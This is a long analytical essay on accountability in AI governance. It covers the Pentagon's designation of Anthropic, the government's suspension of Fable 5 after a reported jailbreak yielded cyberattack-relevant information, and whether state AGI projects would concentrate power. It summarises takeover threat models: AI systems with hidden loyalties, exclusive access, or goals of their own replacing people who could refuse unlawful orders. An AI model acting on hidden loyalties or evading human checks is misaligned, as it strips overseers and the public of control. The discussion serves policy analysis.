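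In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation (order in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges thought that financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

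The two results differ partly because the cases involve different statutes. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the threat need not come from an enemy. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

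The courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth had to hear from the company before deciding. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority in Washington considered the missing steps harmless because they would not have changed his decision. On that reasoning, an official can skip a hearing more safely if he has firmly made up his mind than if he has doubts.

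Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

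In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers.

### An elected government or a supplier free to refuse

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same argument and adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a technology soldiers depend on puts their operations at risk, even if it has no wish to sabotage them. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

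For example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission whenever it wanted an exception to the two limits. A commander under attack should not have to wait for a software company's permission. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military operations beyond the limits in its usage policy.

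Congress has a better claim than Amodei to restrict the army, but it has passed no law written for AI surveillance. A limit of "all lawful uses" therefore depends on existing laws, and in practice the government's own lawyers usually decide first what those laws permit. If they decide in secret, nobody outside the government may ever have a chance to disagree.

Anthropic argued that a supplier does not command anyone by declining to sell something. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The government's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a poor reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using it in its civilian business.

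The answer would be less clear if all the leading developers insisted on the same two limits. A handful of executives would then in effect be making military policy, even if the limits were wise. Congress could avoid this by writing its own limits into law, which would have the democratic authority that a company's terms lack and would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

### The suspension of Fable 5

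Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it turned both models off for everyone.

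The government used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026) identifies the statute as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This guide from a marketing agency is not a strong source, but the claim is plausible because the act allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company that it needs a licence, and export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

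The public evidence consisted mostly of rival descriptions. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the suspected jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

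In a different account, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused." FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's response to the problem. The government had some reason to withhold a technique that criminals might copy, but withholding it left the public unable to tell whether the danger justified the order.

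The warning apparently came from Amazon. According to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the government had asked for the tests. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud supplier, and also competes with it. A responsible partner might well report a dangerous flaw, and Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Still, a company with conflicting interests had helped prompt a government order, and no official process required it to explain its role publicly.

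The suspension ended after negotiations. In late June, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity companies use Mythos 5. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30 in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). DW reports that he withdrew it after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce.

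Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Under the export regulations, a company can generally ask an under secretary of commerce to reconsider a decision, but the under secretary works for Lutnick, who had signed the letter. Congress has also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot use that law to make a judge examine the reasons for a decision. It could still argue in court that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but such a case could easily have lasted longer than the 18 days it took Anthropic to negotiate. Customers would have had an even weaker position, because the order was not addressed to them.

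### The five questions in both cases

The table puts the five questions about accountability to the government in each case.

| Question | Pentagon dispute | Fable 5 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Hegseth, who signed the designations, and the agencies that obeyed Trump | Lutnick signed the letter, though other officials also took part |
| To whom? | Two courts, and the congressional committees that Hegseth had to notify | In practice, almost nobody outside the administration |
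| For what? | Whether the punishment was lawful, but not whether the two limits were wise | Nothing that a court examined |
| On what information? | Emails, sworn statements and a four-page memo | A letter without details and conflicting public statements |
| With what consequences? | One designation cancelled and the other upheld, with no penalty for any official | None for officials, while Anthropic accepted conditions |

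Anthropic did not have to answer to the public for its own choices either. It explained its two limits at length, but only a customer could reject them. It also told the public that the jailbreak was minor, and no independent body checked that claim before the model went back on sale.

### Orders and informal pressure

The Pentagon dispute left far more for judges to examine. The law Hegseth used in the California case required him to consult other officials, put his decision in writing and notify Congress, so Lin could compare Michael's memo with his emails and see that they were inconsistent. Lutnick's letter was also a formal order, but his department did not have to defend its reasons to a judge in the same way. A signed order shows who gave it, but a court can do little with that unless a law also lets it examine the reasons.

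Officials can pressure a company informally without issuing an order. Hegseth made his February threats in a meeting, and Lin relied on a sworn account of it by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. If the company had given in that week, there would have been no blacklisting or lawsuit, and Heck would have had no reason to describe the meeting under oath. The public would have seen only that the company had changed its terms of use.

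The law does forbid some informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA claimed that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. Lin relied on the case when she rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute involved no speech.

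People who were not the direct target have a harder time challenging government pressure in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to harm them in future. Someone who suspected that officials had persuaded a developer to change a model's political answers would face the same problem, because both the developer and the officials could say the change was the developer's own product decision.

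This also makes it hard to know how voluntary some American arrangements are. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September had seen the government blacklist one developer and then force its newest model offline. They may have signed because they agreed with the accord or because they feared similar treatment, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

### When each side can blame the other

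Some people might conclude that control without ownership is the worst arrangement, because the company and the state can each blame the other. The Fable 5 suspension is a good example. An American hospital that lost access on June 12 could not easily say who had cut it off. The Commerce Department had not barred Americans from using the model, and Anthropic could say it had no practical way to keep them connected, especially if it had only 90 minutes to comply, as one source claimed.

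If criminals now used Fable 5 to attack that hospital, Anthropic could point out that the US government had helped to test the safeguards before the release and had lifted its restrictions on June 30. The government could reply that it had only dropped a licence requirement and had never certified the model as safe.

Compulsion can make it even harder to hold anyone accountable. The Defense Production Act protects a company from damages for harm caused by obeying an order under the act. Someone injured by a model that the Pentagon had forced Anthropic to supply might therefore be unable to sue the company, and the government would have its own immunities.

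Something similar happened after the Vietnam War. The government had used the act to make chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with a toxic chemical, which it then sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses could not sue the government over injuries from their military service, so they sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984. Two of the manufacturers sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Congress granted disability benefits to many veterans, but no court made the government pay damages for Agent Orange.

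Informal pressure divides the blame differently. In 2020 the families of four workers who had died of Covid-19 sued Tyson Foods, which had kept its Iowa meat plant open. Tyson said it had acted at the direction of federal officials and wanted a federal court to hear the case. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), an appeals court decided that federal encouragement to stay open was not enough to move the case out of state court. A developer that quietly follows officials' suggestions may likewise have to answer alone for the consequences, without the officials ever having to explain themselves.

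Full government ownership would make it easier to say who was responsible, since a minister could not blame an independent company. But it would also leave no separate company to refuse a demand like Hegseth's. The head of a government laboratory who refused could resign or wait for the president to dismiss her, and neither would necessarily bring the dispute before a judge. Anthropic could refuse, keep operating and sue. Because it did, the public can read Michael's memo and emails, and voters know that the Pentagon insisted on a contract without a specific ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

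However, refusal is a limited check. It did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI, and it takes money and nerve. Anthropic could afford years of litigation, but a smaller company that relied on government contracts might have given in before the deadline. Companies also don't always refuse for good reasons. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, Amodei's refusal left a dangerous model on the market until the government stepped in.

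Even then, the refusal meant that Lutnick had to sign an order. Control without ownership harms accountability most when a company does not resist, because then there may be no signed order, court case or public argument. The worst examples may be ones that outsiders have never heard of, in which officials privately asked a developer for something and it agreed.

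## Whether a single state project would put power beyond checks

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate company with enough money to sue. Rulers have also faced refusals from the people they depended on: soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and taxpayers to fund both. A state with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of these people, whereas earlier state monopolies did not have that effect.

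### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920 nationalist troops occupied Berlin, and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers across the country went on strike. He gave up after four days. Taxpayers have had similar power. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for 11 years but had to summon it in 1640 to pay for a war against the Scots.

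A government that owns an industry still depends on the people who work in it. The Polish state owned the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, but when the workers there went on strike in August 1980, the government had to let them form an independent trade union. Even a government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons needs people to arrest journalists, collect taxes and count votes.

AI might eventually do much of the work that a government now needs people to do, such as running offices, monitoring the population and directing armed machines. The government might then be able to carry on without the cooperation of most of its staff.

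Human refusal was never a reliable check, however. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and his troops went in under other officers. Many dictators have had no trouble finding enough people willing to carry out their orders. AI would therefore make the most difference in countries where many soldiers and officials would refuse.

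### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI more capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which it could weaken the institutions that normally prevent this:

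- **Personal loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Human staff can put the law ahead of their boss, while such systems would not.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The people who build an AI system could secretly make it favour them. Armies and ministries might then adopt it without knowing whom it really served.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of systems that were better than any human at planning, weapons research or hacking. Courts, legislatures and rival officials would have nothing comparable.

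None of these depends on who owns the developer. But a single state project would bring them together, because the officials who command the armed forces would also decide what the only frontier developer trained and who could use it.

The argument depends on AI systems that nobody has built. Equipping an army or police force with new technology also takes time, so legislators might see the danger coming and stop it. But they might not recognise it, because officials could replace staff with AI for ordinary reasons such as cost, without anyone planning a coup. A later leader could then find that few people were left who could refuse orders.

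A leader who replaced most of the government's staff with AI would also be at risk, because few people would be left to notice if the AI had goals of its own.

AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders if their developers trained them to. That could be a better check than human conscience, since a model can't be imprisoned or lose a salary. But in the Anthropic case, the Pentagon treated the possibility of Claude refusing tasks as a security risk, and two of three appeals judges thought the fear reasonable. A government with that attitude would probably not train its own models to refuse its orders.

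### An illustration of refusal

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any study of real officials.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 100 comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so the chance that at least one refuses is 99.4 percent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance of at least one refusal falls to 22.6 percent, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

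The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they rarely do. The table shows how the result changes when some of them decide together, or when AI joins them.

| Whose help the order needs | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|
| 100 people who decide independently | 99.4% |
| 100 people in five units, each of which follows its commander | 22.6% |
| Five people who decide independently | 22.6% |
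| Five loyalists, each with a 1% chance of refusing | 4.9% |
| Many copies of one AI model, which all decide alike with a 5% chance of refusing | 5% |
| Five independent people and a model with a 90% chance of refusing | 92.3% |

Soldiers usually follow their units, so 100 soldiers may provide no more protection than five independent people. A leader can also choose the five most loyal people available. But one refusal can encourage others, as the strikes against Kapp probably did.

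The calculation also assumes that the order fails if any one person refuses. Xu's superiors could replace him, so his refusal did not save the protesters. Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI from the Pentagon either, because OpenAI was willing to supply it. When several companies can do the same job, they can stop a government only if they all refuse. A refusal may still warn the public if people hear about it.

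Copies of an AI model add very little independent judgment. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best models. He says about ten "minds" would then decide almost everything. A single project would reduce that number to between one and three. How often those models refused orders would depend on who trained them, so control of training could matter more than control of any one ministry.

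### One project compared with several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, compares a centralised project with several competing ones. In the paper, centralising means merging the Western developers or closing all but the leading one, which would need substantial help from the US government. That help might amount to nationalisation, but Davidson and Hadshar thought lesser degrees of government control were more likely.

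A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It might not improve safety by much, because regulation could also slow separate companies down. Competition also has some safety benefits, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and a country with a long lead could slow down when the work becomes dangerous without losing it. But China might centralise too, or try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

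Several people who replied to the paper online expected a single project to slow progress, through bureaucracy or because it would be less well run than the best of several companies. Some would welcome the delay because it would leave more time for safety research, but one of the authors replied that slowness from general incompetence was not worth having. Another commenter pointed out that a single project would be easier to stop, since fewer people would have to agree to a pause, and the authors accepted this.

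Davidson and Hadshar were also unsure about security. A single project would have fewer computer systems to protect and more money to protect them with. But foreign spies would try harder, and perhaps sooner, to infiltrate it, and it might employ more people than the separate companies had. They thought centralising would do more to protect models from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

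One commenter answered with a calculation, using numbers the commenter admitted were made up. If spies have a 50 percent chance of breaking into a single project, they might have a 33 percent chance with each of three projects when they divide their effort, and therefore about a 70 percent chance of getting into at least one. The authors replied that security only has to be good enough, even if a single project would do somewhat better. They expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard.

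### The effect on power

Davidson and Hadshar were more confident that one project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the separate companies, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

The rest of the world might also get less use of advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell their best models, but a monopoly can keep the best for itself. One commenter objected that a monopoly would still want to sell, because it could charge very high prices. An author replied that the monopoly could sell weaker models at those prices and use the strongest to extend its lead. That seems plausible for a private monopoly, and a government project that did not need the money would have even less reason to sell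 its best model.

A government could write rules to limit a single project's power, but the project might later ignore them. Competition between several developers is harder to end, because each must keep competing to survive. However, the government can still end it by merging the companies.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess was that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They called this very uncertain, and Forethought labelled the paper a rough research note. They said they would be wrong if several projects could not be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain American companies, or if China did not respond by speeding up. They might also be wrong if somebody designed a single project with reliable limits on its power, but they had not yet seen such a design.

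Their conclusion also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals at less than 10 percent, lower than many of their readers would put it. One commenter argued that anyone who thinks AI is likely to escape human control should care mostly about how careful the first successful project is, and much less about how many other projects there are.

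They did not think a single project was inevitable. The cost of training may force some companies out, but if the market brings in more than twice what it costs to train a frontier model, two developers can split the market and both make money. The government can also get what it wants for national security through contracts. They thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, one project or several, mattered more than the number of projects.

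*AI-Enabled Coups* should not count as independent support for their view, since Davidson and Hadshar also helped to write it.

### More projects, more chances of disaster

The most serious objection in the online discussion came from a commenter who compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are dangerous. If each project independently had a 5 percent chance of producing a catastrophic system, five projects would carry a 22.6 percent risk that at least one would produce one. This is the same arithmetic as in the refusal illustration.

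So independence helps when people are deciding whether to obey an unlawful order, but it adds risk when any one of them can cause a disaster. It also raises the risk of deliberate misuse, because five developers have five sets of executives and insiders, and one group might be enough to use a model for a terrible purpose.

The commenter thought that a good AI system would not offer enough protection from a bad one, because killing or threatening people is easier than defending them. An author argued instead that one good project might protect everybody by showing that dangerous behaviour was common in AI, or by finding a reliable way to prevent it. Other developers would then have no excuse for carrying on as before. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to their competitors.

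Developers publish safety research, and rivals can learn from it, but a company that has learned how to make its models safe and useful has a commercial reason to keep part of the method secret. The projects' risks may also be less independent than the urn comparison implies, because developers hire from one another and use similar techniques. Five projects might all have the same flaw, in which case closing four of them would not make the fifth much safer.

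An author appears to have changed position slightly later, writing in an unsigned reply that two projects are probably better than either one or six. With two, each could expose the other's abuses, and there would be fewer chances of an accident than with six. However, two developers can agree to cooperate much more easily than six, and a government can put pressure on both. There is little evidence for any exact number.

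### Power inside a private company

Companies can also concentrate power, and voters cannot remove the people who run them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how a developer might use its best models internally to improve the next ones, without releasing them, and become extremely powerful before outsiders noticed.

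They give a hypothetical example based on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They assume that better methods now reduce this amount by a factor of three each year. If AI raised the factor to nine, the company would make a year's normal progress in six months, because the square root of nine is three. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles it. Tripling it would mean a factor of 27 a year, and a year's normal progress would take four months.

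If most of the gains came from better software, the company would not need to build new data centres that outsiders could see. It might acquire abilities in intelligence work and hacking that once belonged to states, but "without electoral mandates or constitutional constraints," as Stix and colleagues put it. Regulators might be too slow to respond. Employees would also lose influence once AI could do their jobs, because the staff who forced OpenAI to take Altman back in 2023 had power only because the company needed them.

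Shareholders may not be able to intervene either. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot vote him out. A president eventually has to leave office or win another election, as long as elections remain fair.

But a company starts with less power than a state. It has no army, police force or power to tax, and the government can prosecute its executives or seize its computers. Even a powerful AI company would have to overcome the state or make the state depend on it. Officials who controlled a government developer would have AI in addition to the state's existing powers.

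A government takeover of a dangerously powerful company would remove its executives but give their AI to people who also command the police and the army. Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns would remain if companies merged with a government project. They wrote mainly about companies, and the scenario is hypothetical, but the important conditions, secrecy and exclusive access, could exist under either a company or a government.

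### Who owns the projects and how many there are

People often compare one state project with several private companies, but these differ in both ownership and number. A government could own several laboratories, and one private company could defeat all the others.

| Owner | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| The state | The same leaders control the government and its only frontier developer | Laboratories can criticise one another, but one president may be able to direct them all |
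| Private owners | The government can restrain the company, unless it has come to depend on it | Rivals can expose one another and replace a company that fails, but any of them might cause a disaster |

The United States has had competing state laboratories since 1952, when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The two have checked each other's weapons, so public ownership did not prevent expert criticism. But they served the same government, and when President George H. W. Bush signed a temporary ban on nuclear tests in 1992, both had to stop testing. A president with bad intentions could also give both laboratories the same order.

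AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service until the government broke it up in 1984. The government could do this because it did not need AT&T's permission to enforce the law. It would be harder to break up a company whose models ran the armed forces and did much of the Justice Department's legal work.

Laboratories owned by different democracies would be more independent of one another than several owned by the US government. One commenter recommended a proposal by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio for a coalition to develop several AGIs in coordination. This would reduce the power of any single government, though each member would have to trust the others not to run secret projects.

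A government can also centralise only part of the work. One suggestion is that a single project do the first and most expensive stage of training and test the model for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the model and sell it. This would end racing at the most dangerous stage and give the public a choice of suppliers. But all of the suppliers would depend on the same project, and any hidden loyalty in its model might pass to every product they sold.

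Some commenters thought that strict regulation is also a form of centralisation, because one official body decides who may train which models. It does centralise the decision to stop, since a regulator with enough power could halt every developer at once. But the regulator would not have the models, and it would find it harder to order five companies to help it seize power than to order them to stop work.

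### Training AGI in secret

Having several developers would provide little protection if one of them built AGI in secret. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo predicts that whoever builds it will try to keep it secret for months. He guesses that developers already wait about three to nine months before announcing a new ability. They would have stronger reasons to wait with AGI, since they would fear public anger, faster competition and perhaps an order to shut down.

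He expects the company's leaders to tell the White House, partly to protect themselves. If they hid the project from the president and an employee raised the alarm, the president might close it. If the president already supported the project, he would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. The project would consult few outside experts because each might leak the secret.

As a result, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably end up with a dangerous system that they believed was safe. Even if it were safe and obedient, they could use it to take over the government, or to protect themselves from prosecution for risks they had taken.

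Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make things worse by encouraging competitors. He now believes that competitors will race almost as hard without it, and that China will learn what is happening through spying even if the American public does not. He has also lost some faith in getting well-meaning people to AGI first, because he now thinks such power would tempt them too.

He therefore proposes that developers publish what their best internal models can do, explain publicly why they consider them safe, and promise not to train AGI secretly. At least 10,000 outside researchers could study the models, under close monitoring and without access to the weights. Employees could criticise their company's safety arguments without permission. He accepts that these measures would help some dangerous people learn about new abilities sooner, and he is less confident in them than in his general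 argument.

While developers still need customers and investors, they may be less secretive than he expects. Anthropic told the public about Mythos even though it released the model only to selected organisations. But OpenAI, which had good reason to worry about bad publicity, waited almost a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A government project would not need to advertise, and officials could use secrecy laws to punish employees who spoke out.

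A reader who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that publicity would give ordinary people any real power, because whoever chose the AI's goals, whether the company or the president, would still be in charge. The reader added that if the company tried to hold a public vote on those goals, the government might take over the process, and that no good method exists for combining the wishes of so many people.

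Kokotajlo partly agrees. He says the same small group would still make the decisions, but many more people could find their mistakes and warn others. This would help most while officials, soldiers and employees were still necessary to the project, because they could refuse to take part in what they had learned about. If they learned of it only after AI had replaced them, they might not be able to do much about it.

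## Whether the answer depends on how accountable the state already is

Employees can refuse an order, publish a warning or take officials to court more safely in some countries than in others. This might suggest that a government developer can never be more accountable than the government that controls it. If so, a takeover might be tolerable in a country with strong courts and a strong legislature but hopeless in one without them.

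A state company can answer to regulators and courts that its government does not answer to, but only for as long as the government permits it. When PetroChina, an oil company controlled by the Chinese state, listed in New York in 2000, it had to file audited accounts with American regulators, who could penalise it for lying. No Chinese ministry answers to foreigners in that way. But China would not let American inspectors check the auditors' work, Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from American exchanges, and in August 2022 PetroChina and four other state companies announced that they were leaving those exchanges. Similarly, people can sue the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government owns, over accidents for which a federal department would be immune, but only because Congress allows it.

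### How China directs AI companies

The Chinese government directs AI companies without owning most of them, a method that The Cairo Review calls "state steering". Registration is the most formal part of this method. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Under these rules, a company whose model could influence public opinion must assess the model's security and file details of its algorithm. Officials can also make the company explain its training data. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers were to write at least 500 questions that a model should not answer and check that it refused at least 95 percent of them. The first risk on the standard's list is incitement to overthrow the state.

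This is a form of release authority, but it mainly concerns model output shown to the Chinese public. The 2023 measures do not apply to a model that a company builds and uses only internally, so they leave much the same gap as the American proposals to regulate releases.

The state also influences developers as a supplier and customer. The Cairo Review describes how officials push companies owned by China's central government to build computing centres, join AI projects with private firms and support open-source work. The country's current five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, the evaluation of models and national monitoring of computing capacity. A developer that rents its computers from one state body and sells its models to another has good reason to follow official suggestions, even unwritten ones.

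The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party branch in any business with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires the business to support the branch's activities. The state also sometimes buys small stakes in companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund acquired 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which now develops some of the country's most popular AI models, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. That stake gave the state more influence than the 5 percent stake in OpenAI under discussion in the United States would if it carried no votes.

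According to an essay in The Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's arms industry, whereas American developers work closely with the Pentagon. The claim about Chinese developers is uncertain, since an American official told Reuters in 2025 that one of them, DeepSeek, had helped China's military. The essay predicts that Beijing would consider nationalization only in unusual circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or an indispensable developer resisting official guidance. Even then, Beijing would probably try stricter licences and direct instructions first.

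Chinese companies answer strictly to officials. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration began investigating the company and soon had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later the regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion. It kept some of the alleged violations secret on grounds of national security, and Didi publicly accepted the penalty.

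It is much harder for anyone outside the party to question the officials. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping leads. Companies and citizens can sue government agencies, but not party bodies. The National People's Congress supervises the government in theory but has never rejected the government's annual report. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, says the party has centralised its control over the legal system and regulators, and that Xi has ended the collective leadership meant to prevent abuses of power. Party inspectors punish hundreds of thousands of people every year, including officials, but the party decides whom to investigate and what counts as misconduct.

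Even in China, nationalizing an AI developer could remove the few outside checks that exist. The developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and must disclose their finances and main risks to investors. Several Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, which lets researchers anywhere test the models without permission. A government that took over such a company to protect a military secret would probably stop both the disclosures and the publication of weights.

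### The Dutch order against Nexperia

The Dutch government took power over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, could challenge the move in court. Nexperia makes simple parts such as transistors and diodes, which AI data centres, cars and phones all need. It does not make the processors that train AI models, so it is at the edge of the AI supply chain.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. It was the first use of the act since 1952, according to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that the ministry accused Nexperia of breaking earlier agreements and feared that knowledge and production would move to China. The order gave Karremans a veto but not operating control. For one year, Nexperia needed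 government approval to move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions (Saha, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*, 2025).

The Enterprise Chamber, a part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes about how companies are managed, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, in October. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the judges also appointed a temporary director with the decisive vote and transferred all but one of the shares to a trustee. It describes this as an ordinary procedure under company law, separate from the minister's order. According to CMS, other members of Nexperia's board had been considering bringing such a case before Karremans acted.

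The court's involvement made public information that might otherwise have stayed secret. Its October ruling revealed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Zhang would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted to avoid US trade restrictions. In February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation. They found signs that Zhang had mishandled a conflict of interest, changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues and restricted the powers of European managers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Zhang's lawyers said he was trying to guide the company through political trouble. The judges were examining Zhang's management, so their rulings do not show that the minister's order was lawful.

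Parliament played a smaller part. Its members did not vote on the order before Karremans issued it, and the public heard about it only on October 12. He then explained his decision in letters to parliament, which could question him and withdraw its confidence in him. But he belonged to a caretaker government, and a general election was less than three weeks away.

### What the Dutch courts could not prevent

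China responded to the order by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which assembled and tested many of the company's chips. Honda and other carmakers had to stop some production. China lifted the ban after Trump met Xi in late October, and on November 19 the Dutch government suspended its order as a "show of goodwill". The minister's veto had lasted seven weeks, and foreign pressure and negotiation did more to end it than any Dutch judge or legislator did.

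The court's measures stayed in force, but neither a court nor a parliament in the Netherlands could make managers in China obey. Nexperia's head office stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese factory and accused local managers of ignoring instructions. A year later it still could not get proper financial information from its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

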